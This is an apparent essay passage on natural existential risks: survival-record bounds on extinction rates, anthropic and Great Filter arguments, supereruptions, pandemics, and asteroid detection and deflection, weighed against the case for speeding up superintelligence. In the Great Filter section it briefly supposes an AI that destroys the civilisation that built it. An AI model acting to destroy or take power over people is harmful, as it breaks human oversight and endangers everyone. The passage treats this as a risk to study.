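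Snyder-Beattie and colleagues check their result against other species. The highest estimate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, which gives a typical species about a 1 in 560,000 chance of extinction each year. Other estimates from fossils are several times lower. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median time that human species and their close relatives lasted is 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. Mass extinctions are much rarer, with 18 in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years, even counting minor ones.

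All of this evidence fits well within the ceilings based on 200,000 years. It gives less support to the figure of 1 in 870,000, because the highest mammal estimate is about 1.5 times as high. *Homo* survived for two million years while several of its species died out, so its survival is weaker evidence about the danger to any one species. But modern humans are more numerous and widespread than any of those species were, and they eat almost anything, all of which protects them against extinction.

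The method has two other limits. First, it covers only hazards that have stayed constant or declined, so it can't be used for nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, or natural hazards that modern life has made worse. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Second, it measures the risk of extinction and not of the collapse of civilisation, which hunter-gatherers could not have experienced. Farming is a little over 10,000 years old. Applying the same formula to that record gives, with modest confidence, a ceiling of about 1 in 4,300 a year, or 2.3% a century, for a natural event that would end farming everywhere. The ceiling is this high because the record is short, and nothing in the record looks alarming.

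### The anthropic shadow

One objection is that any species that studies its past will find that it survived, even if it survived only by luck.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrates how survivors' records understate risk, using an eruption the size of Toba, the Sumatran supervolcano that exploded 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of a thousand planets like the Earth, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on all of them. The other 500 would have an eruption, and people would survive on 50. Only 50 of the 550 planets with survivors, or 9%, would therefore have an eruption in their geological record. The real chance was 50%, so the survivors' records would understate it by a factor of 5.5. This factor grows with the deadliness of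 the event. *Anthropic Shadow* concludes that the historical record deserves no confidence for events that nobody could survive.

They expect the bias to be worst for hazards that people estimate mainly from traces on Earth, such as supervolcanoes. The bias is weaker for asteroids and exploding stars, because astronomers can count asteroids directly and watch stars explode in distant galaxies, and neither count depends on what happened to the Earth.

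Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this objection. They assume that after modern humans appear, some further step, such as the invention of language or science, has to happen before anyone can study the past. If this step can happen by chance in any year, the bias is small. Under a high extinction hazard, the few species that reach science must have done so quickly, before disaster struck, so they would have a short history. With a hazard of 1 in 1,000 a year, a typical species that reached science would have a history of only about 1,000 years, whereas humans have a history of 200,000. However slow the step is, correcting for the bias raises the near-certain ceiling on the annual hazard only from about 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000, and the modest ceiling from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

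The correction is large only if science takes a nearly fixed time to develop, such as 195,000 years, and has almost no chance of arriving sooner. This is implausible, according to the paper, because culture does not seem to develop on a fixed schedule. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

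In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that no correction is needed. He imagines an Earthling, Jack, and a Martian, Jill, whose own planet is perfectly safe. Both study the Earth's geological record. Only Jill could have found the Earth dead, but they know the same facts about eruptions and ought to reach the same estimate of the risk. Jill can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence that fatal eruptions are rare, so Jack can too.

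On this view, the factor of 5.5 comes from counting only one of two opposing effects. Given that life survived, the record probably contains fewer eruptions than average, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues describe. But long survival is also evidence that eruptions are infrequent, and the two effects cancel. If *Q* is the chance of surviving one eruption and the record contains *k* eruptions, the chance that none was fatal is *Q*^*k*, whatever the underlying frequency of eruptions. So once Jack has counted the eruptions, he learns nothing more about how often they happen from the fact that he survived them all.

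The same reasoning restores the original survival bounds. The full evidence is that humanity has survived for *T* years and developed science within that time. Its likelihood is *e*^(−*hT*) multiplied by the chance of developing science within *T* years, given survival. The second factor does not depend on *h*, so it does not change the relative likelihood of different values of *h*.

Part of Thomas's case depends on the disputed question of whether people should match their beliefs to known chances before or after taking into account who they are. *Against Anthropic Shadow* criticises the idea for a different reason: the effect appears only if people treat themselves as random draws from a very specific group. Thomas seems to be right, but the dispute matters little here because, even if Thomas is wrong, the correction is less than a factor of two unless intelligence evolves on a fixed timetable.

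### The silent sky

In *The Great Filter*, Hanson (1998) asked how far humanity has already got past the obstacle between lifeless matter and a civilisation that spreads among the stars. Kenzi Amodei's Great Filter objection to Bostrom concerns dangers that are missing from the record because they have not happened yet.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, Amodei notes that astronomers can detect about 10²² stars but have never seen a civilisation around any of them. If the obstacle to visible civilisations is in the past, perhaps because life almost never begins, there is nothing to worry about. If it is in the future, humanity will probably fail as everyone else did. She adds that the obstacle is probably not the kind of AI that Bostrom feared, because a superintelligence that killed its makers and then turned the galaxy into computers would be as visible as its makers would have been.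 The lack of visible civilisations is therefore evidence of some other danger, probably one that arrives before superintelligence.

One step in this argument is the claim that the obstacle is more likely to be ahead. It rests on the self-indication assumption, under which one reasons as though picked at random from all possible observers. This favours theories in which many observers share one's situation. Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* (2010) works through a simple case with three worlds that start out equally likely, each with the obstacle at a different stage. The world in which it comes after the human stage contains more civilisations like ours, because fewer have died out before reaching that stage. Under the assumption, that world becomes three times as likely as either of the others, and with realistic numbers of planets the ratio would be enormous.

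The main reply, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), questions whether the silence needs explaining. People usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying a string of best guesses, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of planets with life. This hides how uncertain the guesses are. In the paper's toy example, nine factors each have a best guess of 0.1. Multiplied together, they imply about a hundred civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and a negligible chance of an empty one. But if each factor could equally well be anything between 0 and 0.2, the chance of an empty galaxy rises to 21%, because a few low factors are enough to leave it empty.

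Using more realistic ranges, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" estimates a 52% chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy, before considering that we have seen no sign of other civilisations. This silence raises the chance to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations are included. It mainly lowers estimates for the factor scientists know least about, the origin of life. The median estimate for that factor falls between 7-fold and 10³⁷-fold, while the median lifespan of a civilisation falls by at most half. The paper therefore concludes that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. It adds that a future obstacle would have to be extremely reliable to explain the silence, because even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the remaining 1% could still spread widely enough for us to see them.

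This does not fully answer Amodei, because the calculation does not use the self-indication assumption. *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations* (Olson and Ord, 2021) does use it, which makes the outlook worse. Let *q* be the chance that a civilisation like ours goes on to spread across the universe. In the paper's model, the assumption divides the initial probability of each value of *q* by *q*, which favours low values. Someone initially split evenly between *q* = 10% and *q* = 90% would end up 90% sure of the lower figure. Even if we searched the sky and found nobody, this shift would reverse only if we survived long enough to begin expanding.

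However, the shift applies to every independent danger that all civilisations face on the way, not just those that come before AI. Amodei's exception for a visible, expanding AI is reasonable, but as a commenter on her argument noted, an AI could destroy a civilisation and never leave its planet. *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* (2024) considers whether AI itself is the obstacle. If AI is one of the dangers, the same reasoning raises the estimated risk of both waiting and building.

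The self-indication assumption may also be wrong. In Olson and Ord's model, it predicts that the fastest practical spacecraft will be surprisingly slow. Someone who thought top speeds of 10% and 90% of the speed of light were equally likely would have to become 99.9% sure of the slower one. If engineers later build much faster probes, that would also discredit the extra pessimism about human survival.

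*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) disputes the idea that evolution had to pass several very improbable steps to produce humans, which it treats as necessary to the Great Filter. But if those steps were easy, civilisations should be more common, and our failure to detect any becomes harder to explain. Finding ancient life on Mars would be bad news for the same reason, because it would suggest that life starts easily.

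Humanity's long survival makes it unlikely that the obstacle is a steady natural hazard. The risk of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, and even at that rate nature would stop only about 7% of civilisations in a thousand years. A danger that stops nearly all of them must be new, and presumably comes from technology. Amodei's argument is therefore some reason to worry more about technologies that haven't been invented yet, but not about natural hazards such as volcanoes. It also provides no estimate of the yearly risk, because the obstacle could be centuries away and so add nothing to the risk of a thirty-year delay.

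### Supereruptions

Supereruptions, which throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material, are the difficult case among natural hazards because nobody knows how to prevent one and their estimated frequency has risen sharply. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues list a 2004 estimate of one every 1.1 million years and a 2018 estimate of one every 17,000 years. The 2018 estimate implies a chance of about 1 in 570 over thirty years and 1 in 170 over a century, compared with about 1 in 11,000 over a century under the 2004 estimate.

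At a rate of one every 17,000 years, supereruptions are about five times as frequent as extinctions could be under the modest-confidence ceiling, so most cannot have come close to ending the species. People have probably lived through about a dozen of them at that rate. If each had carried a one-in-five chance of extinction, humanity would have had only a 7% chance of surviving all twelve. The revision therefore suggests that supereruptions are much more likely than previously estimated, but that a typical one is less deadly.

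Toba was the most severe eruption of the past two million years. Ćirković and colleagues describe it as a near miss that may have left only about a thousand people alive, but most evidence since then is against this. Sediments in East Africa show no severe volcanic winter, although they record average conditions over decades and could miss a short one. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption. Most great ape populations did not crash at the time, with the possible exceptions of eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans.

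Most of the danger to people far from the volcano comes from sulphur. An explosive eruption carries sulphur gases into the stratosphere, where they form droplets that reflect sunlight. The droplets stay up for a few years because they are too high for rain to wash out. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia, which had roughly a tenth of the output of a supereruption, cooled the world by about half a degree. The next year, New England had summer frosts, and Europe had failed harvests and food riots. A supereruption would do far more damage, but nobody knows how much more. The cooling depends on how much sulphur the magma contains, but it does not increase in proportion to the sulphur, because more sulphur forms larger droplets, which fall out faster. Climate model estimates for a Toba-sized eruption range from a few degrees of cooling to about ten. Even a few degrees could ruin harvests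 in several major farming regions for more than one year.

Monitoring can give people near a volcano time to leave. Instruments can detect the earthquakes, ground swelling and gas that rising magma causes. In 1991 Philippine and American scientists saw these signs at Mount Pinatubo and got tens of thousands of people out before the main eruption. Evacuation would not protect harvests from a supereruption, so the main use of a warning would be to give governments time to store food. Nobody has ever watched a supereruption build up, so it is unclear whether the warning would last weeks or decades, or how often similar signs would be false alarms.

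The world's grain stocks usually cover only a few months of consumption, and China holds about half of them. Suppose that harvests fell by half for two years and that stocks held four months of normal use. Spread over the two years, the stocks would add 17% to the remaining 50%, for a total of about 67% of normal use. That would be just enough if people slaughtered most of their livestock and ate the feed grain themselves, because roughly a third of the grain crop normally goes to animals. In practice, governments would ban exports and prices would rise beyond what poor people can pay, so many millions could still starve.

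If the cold lasted longer, people would need food that requires little or no sunlight. Mushrooms grow on dead wood. Factories can turn plant fibre into sugar, and some bacteria live on natural gas and make protein that companies already sell as animal feed. Farmers could also move potatoes and other hardy crops towards the tropics, and seaweed tolerates dim light. Nobody has shown that these sources could feed billions of people. Expanding them would take a year or more and require working power stations, factories and trade, so people would have to live on stored grain in the meantime. Governments could prepare for most of this now with existing technology, and the same preparations would help after a large asteroid impact.

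Extinction is much less likely than mass famine. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review of possible causes, notes that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all the environments people inhabit and leave any survivors unable to support themselves. A famine that killed 99% of humanity would be the worst event in history, but about 80 million people would survive, many more than were alive before farming began. Fishing communities and people in the warmest regions would have the best chances, and the sky would begin to clear within a few years.

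Nobody can prevent a supereruption today, but humanity would survive one as long as some people could eat for a few years. A superintelligence might save a great many lives by organising the food supply, but it would not be needed to prevent extinction.

Flood basalts are a larger kind of volcanic event, in which lava pours out for many thousands of years. Scientists have linked several of them to mass extinctions. They occur about once every 32 million years, so the chance that one begins within a century is around 1 in 320,000. They also leave far more time to respond than an explosive eruption does.

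### Natural pandemics

Natural pandemics are more frequent than supereruptions and kill more people over time. An epidemic that kills over 1% of humanity happens about once every three centuries, at the historical rate that teams in the Persuasion Tournament mostly used. The 1918 influenza was one such epidemic. Yet Bostrom points out that this pandemic and the two world wars are barely visible on a graph of world population over the past century.

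Natural diseases rarely threaten a whole species, in part because a germ that kills its hosts quickly has less time to spread. Some people also live in isolated places, and some have natural resistance. The survival record supports this, but less firmly than it does for volcanoes, because air travel and dense cities can turn a disease that would once have died out locally into a worldwide one. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues show that the record can still help test claims about today's risk. For natural disease to have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year, modern conditions must have made it at least 14 times as dangerous as nature ever was, and perhaps 870 times. That is possible, but anyone who claims it has to explain what changed and why vaccines and hospitals do not offset it.

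### Exploding stars and vacuum decay

A supernova close enough to threaten life on Earth occurs about once in 100 million years, and a gamma-ray burst, a more powerful kind of stellar explosion, about once in 170 million. Over thirty years, the chances are roughly 1 in 3 million and 1 in 6 million. These are the chances of the explosions, not of human extinction, as some people might well survive. As with volcanic eruptions, nobody can prevent them.

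Nobody would survive vacuum decay, a speculative event in which space itself shifts into a more stable state. The change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Some people feared that particle accelerators might trigger it. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing more violent collisions for billions of years, and the Earth and Moon are still here. Ćirković and colleagues object that if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to observe it. In 2005 the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom avoided this problem by using the Earth's age. If such events were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed fairly late. Their method gives an average wait of at least 2.5 billion years, with 95% confidence. Thomas, who doesn't think our survival biases the evidence, gets at least 4.5 billion from the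 fact that no such event has happened here since the Big Bang. Either way, the chance over thirty years is below 1 in 80 million. Even that risk is hard to count as one a superintelligence would remove, because nobody could see the event coming.

Bostrom warns that when a calculation gives a figure this small, the chance that the calculation is wrong may be larger than the figure itself. Suppose there is a 1% chance that scientists have badly misjudged some natural danger. Humanity's survival record still implies that the risk from a steady hazard is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 a year, so the possible mistake adds at most about 1 in 1.4 million a year, or 1 in 47,000 over thirty years.

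## Asteroids and comets: finding them and turning them aside

People can prevent an asteroid impact, unlike a supereruption, if they know about it early enough. This work, called planetary defence, involves finding the object, working out whether it will hit Earth, agreeing on a response and carrying it out.

### How often asteroids hit

Small asteroids vastly outnumber large ones, so small impacts are far more common. The intervals below are NASA's round figures. The thirty-year chances are calculated from those intervals, without using what astronomers already know about individual asteroids.

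| Diameter | Likely effect | Average interval | Chance in 30 years | Share already found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | Explodes in the air, injures people | 100 years | 1 in 4 | Under 1% |
| 140 m | Devastates a region | 20,000 years | 1 in 670 | Under half |
| 1 km | Harvests fail worldwide | 700,000 years | 1 in 23,000 | About 95% |
| 10 km | Mass extinction | 100 million years | 1 in 3.3 million | Probably all |

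The asteroid that exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013 was about 20 m across. It injured some 1,500 people, mostly with broken glass. A 1 km asteroid has more than 100,000 times as much mass, and its impact might throw up enough dust and soot to dim sunlight worldwide. It is uncertain how large an asteroid must be to cause a global catastrophe, because none that large has hit Earth in recorded history.

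For the larger asteroids, the thirty-year chances greatly overstate the present danger. Once astronomers find an asteroid and work out that its orbit will miss the Earth for the next century, it no longer adds to the risk for that century. *The Precipice* puts the chance of a hit by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across at 1 in 6,000 for an average century. Astronomers have found about 95% of these and none is on course to hit, so the chance for the next century is about 1 in 120,000. For asteroids over 10 km, the chance falls from 1 in 1.5 million to less than 1 in 150 million. Astronomers lowered these estimates using telescopes and computers, without moving any asteroids.

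### The search

Astronomers look for asteroids by photographing the same patch of sky several times and picking out the dots that move. In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids over 1 km within ten years, and astronomers met that target only a few years late. In 2005 Congress set the same target for those over 140 m, with a deadline of 2020, which NASA missed by a wide margin. These asteroids are faint, many reflect only a few per cent of the sunlight that hits them, and for years nobody paid for a telescope big enough to find most of them.

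The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile should help a good deal. Astronomers have discovered over 11,000 new asteroids in its preliminary data alone (University of Washington, 2026). Of these, 33 are near-Earth objects, which are asteroids and comets that come within 1.3 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. The largest of the 33 are about 500 m wide, according to BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *11,000 new asteroids discovered by a brand new observatory*, so some sizeable ones are still to be found. Rubin could eventually find nearly 90,000 more near-Earth objects and raise the known share of those over 140 m wide to around 70%.

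NASA's NEO Surveyor, an infrared space telescope, is meant to find many of the rest. A dark asteroid absorbs most of the sunlight that hits it and gives it off as heat, so it can be bright in infrared when almost invisible to an ordinary telescope. Infrared brightness is also a better guide to an asteroid's size than visible brightness. NASA JPL, which manages the mission, gives a launch date of no earlier than September 2027. In October 2026, NASA (2026) reported progress on the sunshade, the spacecraft's largest component.

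NEO Surveyor could have flown sooner. According to Space Odyssey Hub's *NEO Surveyor*, a White House budget request cut the mission's funding by about 75% and pushed its launch from 2026 to 2028, before Congress restored the money. *Startvorbereitung von NEO Surveyor*, a German collection of news reports, quotes a supporter of the mission asking how many global problems people know how to solve for about $1 billion.

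### How the odds rise and then collapse

A newly discovered asteroid has an uncertain orbit because astronomers have watched it for only a few days or weeks. Small errors in its estimated speed cause errors in its predicted position that grow over the years, mostly along its direction of travel, so its possible positions on a future date form a long, thin strip. If the strip crosses the Earth, the chance of impact is roughly the Earth's width divided by the length of the strip.

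Suppose the strip is 1.3 million km long. The Earth is about 13,000 km wide, so the chance of an impact is 1%. More observations shorten the strip to 430,000 km, and if the Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. Then the strip shrinks again, the Earth falls outside it and the chance drops to zero. The chance can therefore rise for weeks even though the asteroid is going to miss. Of a hundred asteroids with a 3% chance of hitting, about 97 should end this way, and for the other three the chance would climb to 100%.

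The estimated chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4, roughly 60 m across, would hit Earth rose and then fell, which is the usual pattern. A NASA-funded telescope in Chile found the asteroid in late December 2024, and astronomers soon identified 22 December 2032 as a possible impact date. The odds passed 1% on 27 January 2025 and, according to Particle.news' *Webb Data Confirms Asteroid 2024 YR4 Will Safely Fly Past the Moon*, peaked near 3.1%. That was higher than the 2.7% that the larger asteroid Apophis had briefly reached in 2004. Within about a week of the peak, the chance was below 1 in 10,000.

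Astronomers took longer to rule out an impact on the Moon. As the strip shrank away from the Earth, it still covered the Moon, and the chance of a lunar impact rose to 4.3%. From the spring of 2025 the asteroid was too faint for every telescope except the James Webb Space Telescope. Astronomers observed it with Webb on 18 and 26 February 2026, when it was around 280 million miles away, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Slam Into the Moon, According to NASA*. The observations showed that it will pass 21,200 km above the lunar surface in 2032, with no chance of a collision. NASA (2026) stresses that the asteroid's path had not changed, only the precision of the prediction. It also sees no significant risk to the Earth from 2024 YR4 over the next century.

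The outcome was partly luck. If the Earth had still been inside the strip when the asteroid faded, governments might have faced odds of several per cent with no way to refine them from the ground until it came back into view in 2028. That would have left four years to build a spacecraft and get it there. Webb can shorten such gaps. AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* describes a calculation by Julien de Wit's team for a 10 m asteroid on the same path, which found that astronomers could rule out an impact before losing sight of it with Webb but not with ground-based telescopes.

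### Who decides

The International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first formal warning to the UN's space office two days after the odds of asteroid 2024 YR4 hitting Earth passed 1% (Space Daily, *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*, 2026). The network, made up of observatories and space agencies, issues a warning when an asteroid more than 10 m across has at least a 1% chance of hitting Earth, and the UN office passes the warning on to governments. Space agencies compare possible missions through a separate body, the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group.

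Neither body can order a launch. The few governments with suitable rockets would have to decide, and a failed attempt could move the impact from one country to another. Before astronomers know exactly where an asteroid will hit, the possible impact points form a line across the globe. For 2024 YR4, the line ran from the eastern Pacific through South America and Africa to South Asia. A push too weak to make the asteroid miss Earth would move the impact point along this line. The country that launched the spacecraft would then share responsibility for where the asteroid fell. Governments have not agreed who may take that risk or who would pay for the damage.

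### How hard a push

The best way to deflect an asteroid, given enough time, is to speed it up or slow it down along its orbit. This changes how long each orbit takes, so the asteroid crosses the Earth's orbit before the Earth arrives or after it has left. A sideways push mostly makes the asteroid swing back and forth around its old path, and the effect doesn't build up.

The size of the push follows from two standard results about orbits. Let *v* be the asteroid's speed, *r* its present distance from the Sun, *a* its average distance and *P* the length of its year. *GM* stands for the strength of the Sun's gravity. Then

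*v*² = *GM*(2/*r* − 1/*a*).

A sudden push changes *v* by a small amount Δ*v* but leaves *r* as it was. Differentiating gives 2*v*Δ*v* = *GM*Δ*a*/*a*². On a nearly circular orbit *GM* is equal to *av*², so

Δ*a*/*a* = 2Δ*v*/*v*.

By Kepler's third law, *P* is proportional to *a*^(3/2), and therefore

Δ*P*/*P* = (3/2) × Δ*a*/*a* = 3Δ*v*/*v*.

After one orbit the asteroid is late by Δ*P*. In that time it would have travelled *v*Δ*P*, or 3*P*Δ*v*. The same delay accumulates on every later orbit, so after a time *t* the asteroid is behind its old position by

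displacement = 3 × Δ*v* × *t*.

(A forward push makes it late, oddly enough, because it moves into a wider and slower orbit.)

An asteroid on course for a direct hit has to move by at least one Earth radius, or 6,371 km, to miss. With ten years (about 316 million seconds) left before impact, the required change in speed is 6,371 km divided by 3 × 316 million seconds, which is 0.67 cm per second. With thirty years left it is 0.22 cm per second, and with one year left it is 6.7 cm per second. In practice engineers would want a larger change, both to leave a safety margin and because the Earth's gravity pulls in asteroids that would otherwise just miss. For an asteroid approaching at 15 km per second, this pull makes the Earth a target about 25% wider. The formula is only approximate for elongated orbits, and it doesn't apply when less than about one orbit remains.

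### DART and Hera

People have tried to deflect an asteroid once. On 26 September 2022 NASA's 580 kg DART spacecraft struck Dimorphos, a 151 m asteroid that orbits a larger one, Didymos, at 6.1 km per second. Neither asteroid threatened the Earth. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) explains that NASA chose a pair because astronomers could measure the change in Dimorphos's tight orbit around Didymos far more easily than a tiny change in a single asteroid's path around the Sun.

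Before the impact, Dimorphos took 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit, moving at about 17.4 cm per second. DART shortened this by 33 minutes, or 4.6%. The relation Δ*P*/*P* = 3Δ*v*/*v* applies to this orbit too, so the speed changed by a third of 4.6%, or about 2.7 mm per second.

That is more than the spacecraft's momentum alone could have produced. Dimorphos has a mass of roughly 4.3 billion kg, and if DART had stuck to it, the change would have been about 0.8 mm per second. The rest came from rock that the impact threw backwards, which pushed the asteroid forwards like exhaust from a rocket. Planetary scientists call the total momentum given to the asteroid, divided by the spacecraft's own momentum, the momentum enhancement factor. After allowing for the angle of the impact, they put it at about 3.6. But because nobody had measured Dimorphos's mass, the estimate runs from 2.2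 to 4.9 across the plausible range of densities.

DART's push of 2.7 mm per second would shift an asteroid the size of Dimorphos by one Earth radius in about 25 years. With ten years' notice, the same shift would require two or three such impacts or one heavier spacecraft, which is modest for an asteroid that could devastate a region.

The European Space Agency's Hera spacecraft reached the pair in November 2026 to examine the result. Scientists had disagreed about whether DART had left a crater, reshaped Dimorphos or barely changed it. YubaNet's *Hera reveals stadium-sized asteroid crater from spacecraft impact* (2026) quotes Patrick Michel, Hera's principal investigator, as saying that it did all three. A crater the size of a sports stadium spans the asteroid's full width and has flattened the side that DART hit, while the rest of the surface looks as it did in 2022. Dimorphos used to keep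 one face towards Didymos but now tumbles chaotically. Hundreds of boulders, which nobody had expected, are moving around the pair.

The boulders matter for any plan to strike the same asteroid several times, because later spacecraft might have to fly through debris from the first impact. Hera's team also has to take them into account as the spacecraft moves closer. The larger problem is predicting how much an impact will deflect an asteroid. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) reports that the deflection was greater than models had predicted. That was welcome in a test, but planners of a real mission need to know beforehand how hard the impact will push the asteroid. Better measurements of the mass and the crater will help determine the enhancement factor for Dimorphos, but not for asteroids of solid rock or metal, which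 may throw back much less debris.

China is planning a different kind of test. Ling (2026) reports in *China plans to hit an asteroid with a Mach 26 projectile* that a team led by Li Mingtao of the Chinese space agency wants to hit an asteroid at more than 9 km per second in 2029 or 2030 and change its orbit relative to the Earth, "or even break up its structure". The candidate, 2015 XF261, is only about 30 m across. Sun Langchen (2026) writes in *China eyes first kinetic impact test for asteroid defense* that an observer spacecraft would arrive months before the 580 kg impactor to study the target. Simulations predict that the impact would shift the asteroid by hundreds to thousands of kilometres after a year.

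If the asteroid has a density like that of Dimorphos, the impactor would deliver around 300 times as much energy per kilogram of asteroid as DART did, and the asteroid could well shatter. Shattering a 30 m asteroid on a safe path is fairly harmless, but if a larger one on a collision course shattered, some big pieces might still hit Earth. The test would therefore provide information that DART could not. The project is still a feasibility study, although Chinese scientists had earlier proposed a launch around 2027.

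### When it would take a nuclear device

An asteroid's mass grows with the cube of its diameter, so it is much harder to change a larger asteroid's speed by the same amount. The next table scales up DART's result to show the total spacecraft mass needed to displace an asteroid by one Earth radius, assuming the same impact speed, asteroid density and momentum enhancement.

| Asteroid's diameter | 1 year between push and impact date | 10 years | 30 years |
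|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 14 tonnes | 1.4 tonnes | 0.5 tonnes |
| 500 m | 520 tonnes | 52 tonnes | 17 tonnes |
| 1 km | 4,200 tonnes | 420 tonnes | 140 tonnes |

The most powerful rockets that have flown beyond Earth orbit can send a few tens of tonnes there, so several launches could deflect a 500 m asteroid with a decade or more of notice. A 1 km asteroid would take a large fleet even with thirty years' notice. With one year's notice, ordinary impactors would work only against smaller asteroids.

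The alternative is a nuclear explosion, usually proposed to take place some distance from the asteroid. X-rays from the blast vaporise a thin layer of the surface, the vapour shoots away, and the recoil pushes the asteroid in the other direction. This spreads the force over a whole side and is less likely to break the asteroid apart than a bomb on the surface. In 2024 physicists at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States tested the principle by firing intense X-ray pulses at pieces of quartz and glass about a centimetre across. The pieces shot off at around 70 metres per second.

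Nobody has tried to deflect an asteroid with a nuclear explosion, and doing so would raise legal problems. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 prohibits nuclear explosions in space, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibits stationing nuclear weapons there. Governments would probably set these rules aside if a 1 km asteroid were certain to hit Earth. They would find it much harder to agree on a test beforehand, so the first attempt might have to be on an asteroid already on course to hit.

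### Where the defence fails

Long-period comets are the worst case. They fall towards the Sun from far beyond the planets, on orbits that take from centuries to millions of years, so no survey can catalogue them decades ahead. Astronomers discovered the comet NEOWISE in March 2020, and it passed closest to the Sun that July. They found the comet Siding Spring 22 months before it passed within about 140,000 km of Mars in 2014.

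With six months left, a delay has no time to build up over repeated orbits, so the displacement is roughly Δ*v* × *t*. Moving a comet by one Earth radius then requires a velocity change of about 40 cm per second, sixty times what an asteroid needs with ten years' notice. Many comets are also several kilometres wide. Rubin may give a few years' warning of some comets, but this would help only if a large interceptor were nearly ready. Comet impacts are rare. By most estimates they account for about 1% of all impacts, although their share is probably higher among the largest.

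Objects from the direction of the Sun are a more common but less serious problem. Ground-based telescopes work at night, so astronomers can't see an asteroid that approaches from the daytime sky, which is why nobody saw the Chelyabinsk asteroid coming. But a large asteroid passes through the inner solar system many times before it hits anything, and on most of those passes it appears in the night sky at some point. The blind spot therefore mostly prevents last-minute warnings of small asteroids. NEO Surveyor will search closer to the Sun than ground-based telescopes can. *China announces plan to build early-warning system for dangerous asteroids* (Jones, 2026) reports that China also plans spacecraft to watch this part of the sky.

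No interceptor is ready to launch. DART took years to design and build and then ten months to reach its target. At a planetary defence conference in 2021, specialists worked through a hypothetical case in which astronomers discover an asteroid six months before it hits. They concluded that no mission could leave in time, so the only option was to evacuate the area. Evacuation would save most lives if the asteroid were the size of 2024 YR4 and the possible impact points did not span a continent. Keeping a spare spacecraft in storage would cut the delay by years, but it would cost several hundred million dollars and might go unused for centuries.

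### Deflection as a weapon

In 1994 the astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned that a powerful system for deflecting asteroids might create more danger than it removed. Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto a collision course, and for every asteroid that strikes the Earth, a few thousand of the same size pass closer than the Moon. Sagan and Ostro wanted astronomers to keep searching for asteroids while governments held off building the means to move large ones.

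The worry about misuse is reasonable. If the chance of a natural impact by an asteroid between 1 and 10 km across is 1 in 120,000 for the next century, then a 1 in 100,000 chance that somebody deliberately causes one in that time would cancel the benefit of a perfect defence. It is hard to be confident that the risk of misuse is lower than that.

But the threat depends heavily on the kind of deflection system. A push like DART's would move an asteroid the size of Dimorphos by about 2,600 km over ten years. An attacker would need an asteroid that was already going to miss by less than that, and there are very few of those. Bringing in one that passes at the distance of the Moon would take around 150 times the push, and much better aim than a simple deflection needs. Astronomers would see the orbit change, and other governments would have years to push the asteroid back. A state that wanted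 to destroy a city could do it with missiles in half an hour. Small impactors like DART therefore seem safe enough to develop. Sagan and Ostro's argument has more force against the large nuclear interceptors that people would want on standby for comets, and against any future technology that made large asteroids easy to steer, whoever or whatever controlled it.

### What is missing

Asteroid defence is short of telescopes, rockets and money, and it lacks an agreement on who acts. The physics of deflection is simple, and software can already work out an orbit in seconds. DART, which cost about $325 million, hit a 151 m target on the first attempt. A budget request delayed NEO Surveyor, and a more intelligent designer would not have got it launched sooner. Narrow AI can help astronomers find faint asteroids in telescope images, but people still have to build the telescopes.

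A superintelligence could help more against a long-period comet, because the best available plan is to launch an untested nuclear device on a rocket that nobody has prepared. But people mostly know what they would have to build, and they have chosen not to build it because the danger is so small. Suppose, very pessimistically, that every impact by an asteroid over 1 km caused an existential catastrophe, and that comets doubled the remaining chance to 1 in 60,000 a century. If safety work cut the AI risk by 10% a year, then by Binder's formula, launching a superintelligence to prevent these impacts would be justified only once the AI risk had fallen to about 1 in 600,000.

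## How likely an engineered pandemic is

Humanity's long survival limits how high the risk from volcanoes and natural diseases could plausibly be, and astronomers have individually ruled out most large asteroids as threats. We have no comparable evidence about engineered pandemics. Scientists have been able to splice genes only since the early 1970s. By the rule of three, half a century without a catastrophe gives an upper limit of about 6% on the annual risk, which is too high to be of much use.

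Unlike asteroids, attackers can also adapt to defenses. Someone who wants to start a pandemic can find out what governments are watching for and try something else. Past success in stopping attacks is therefore weaker evidence about the next one than it would be if attackers couldn't adapt.

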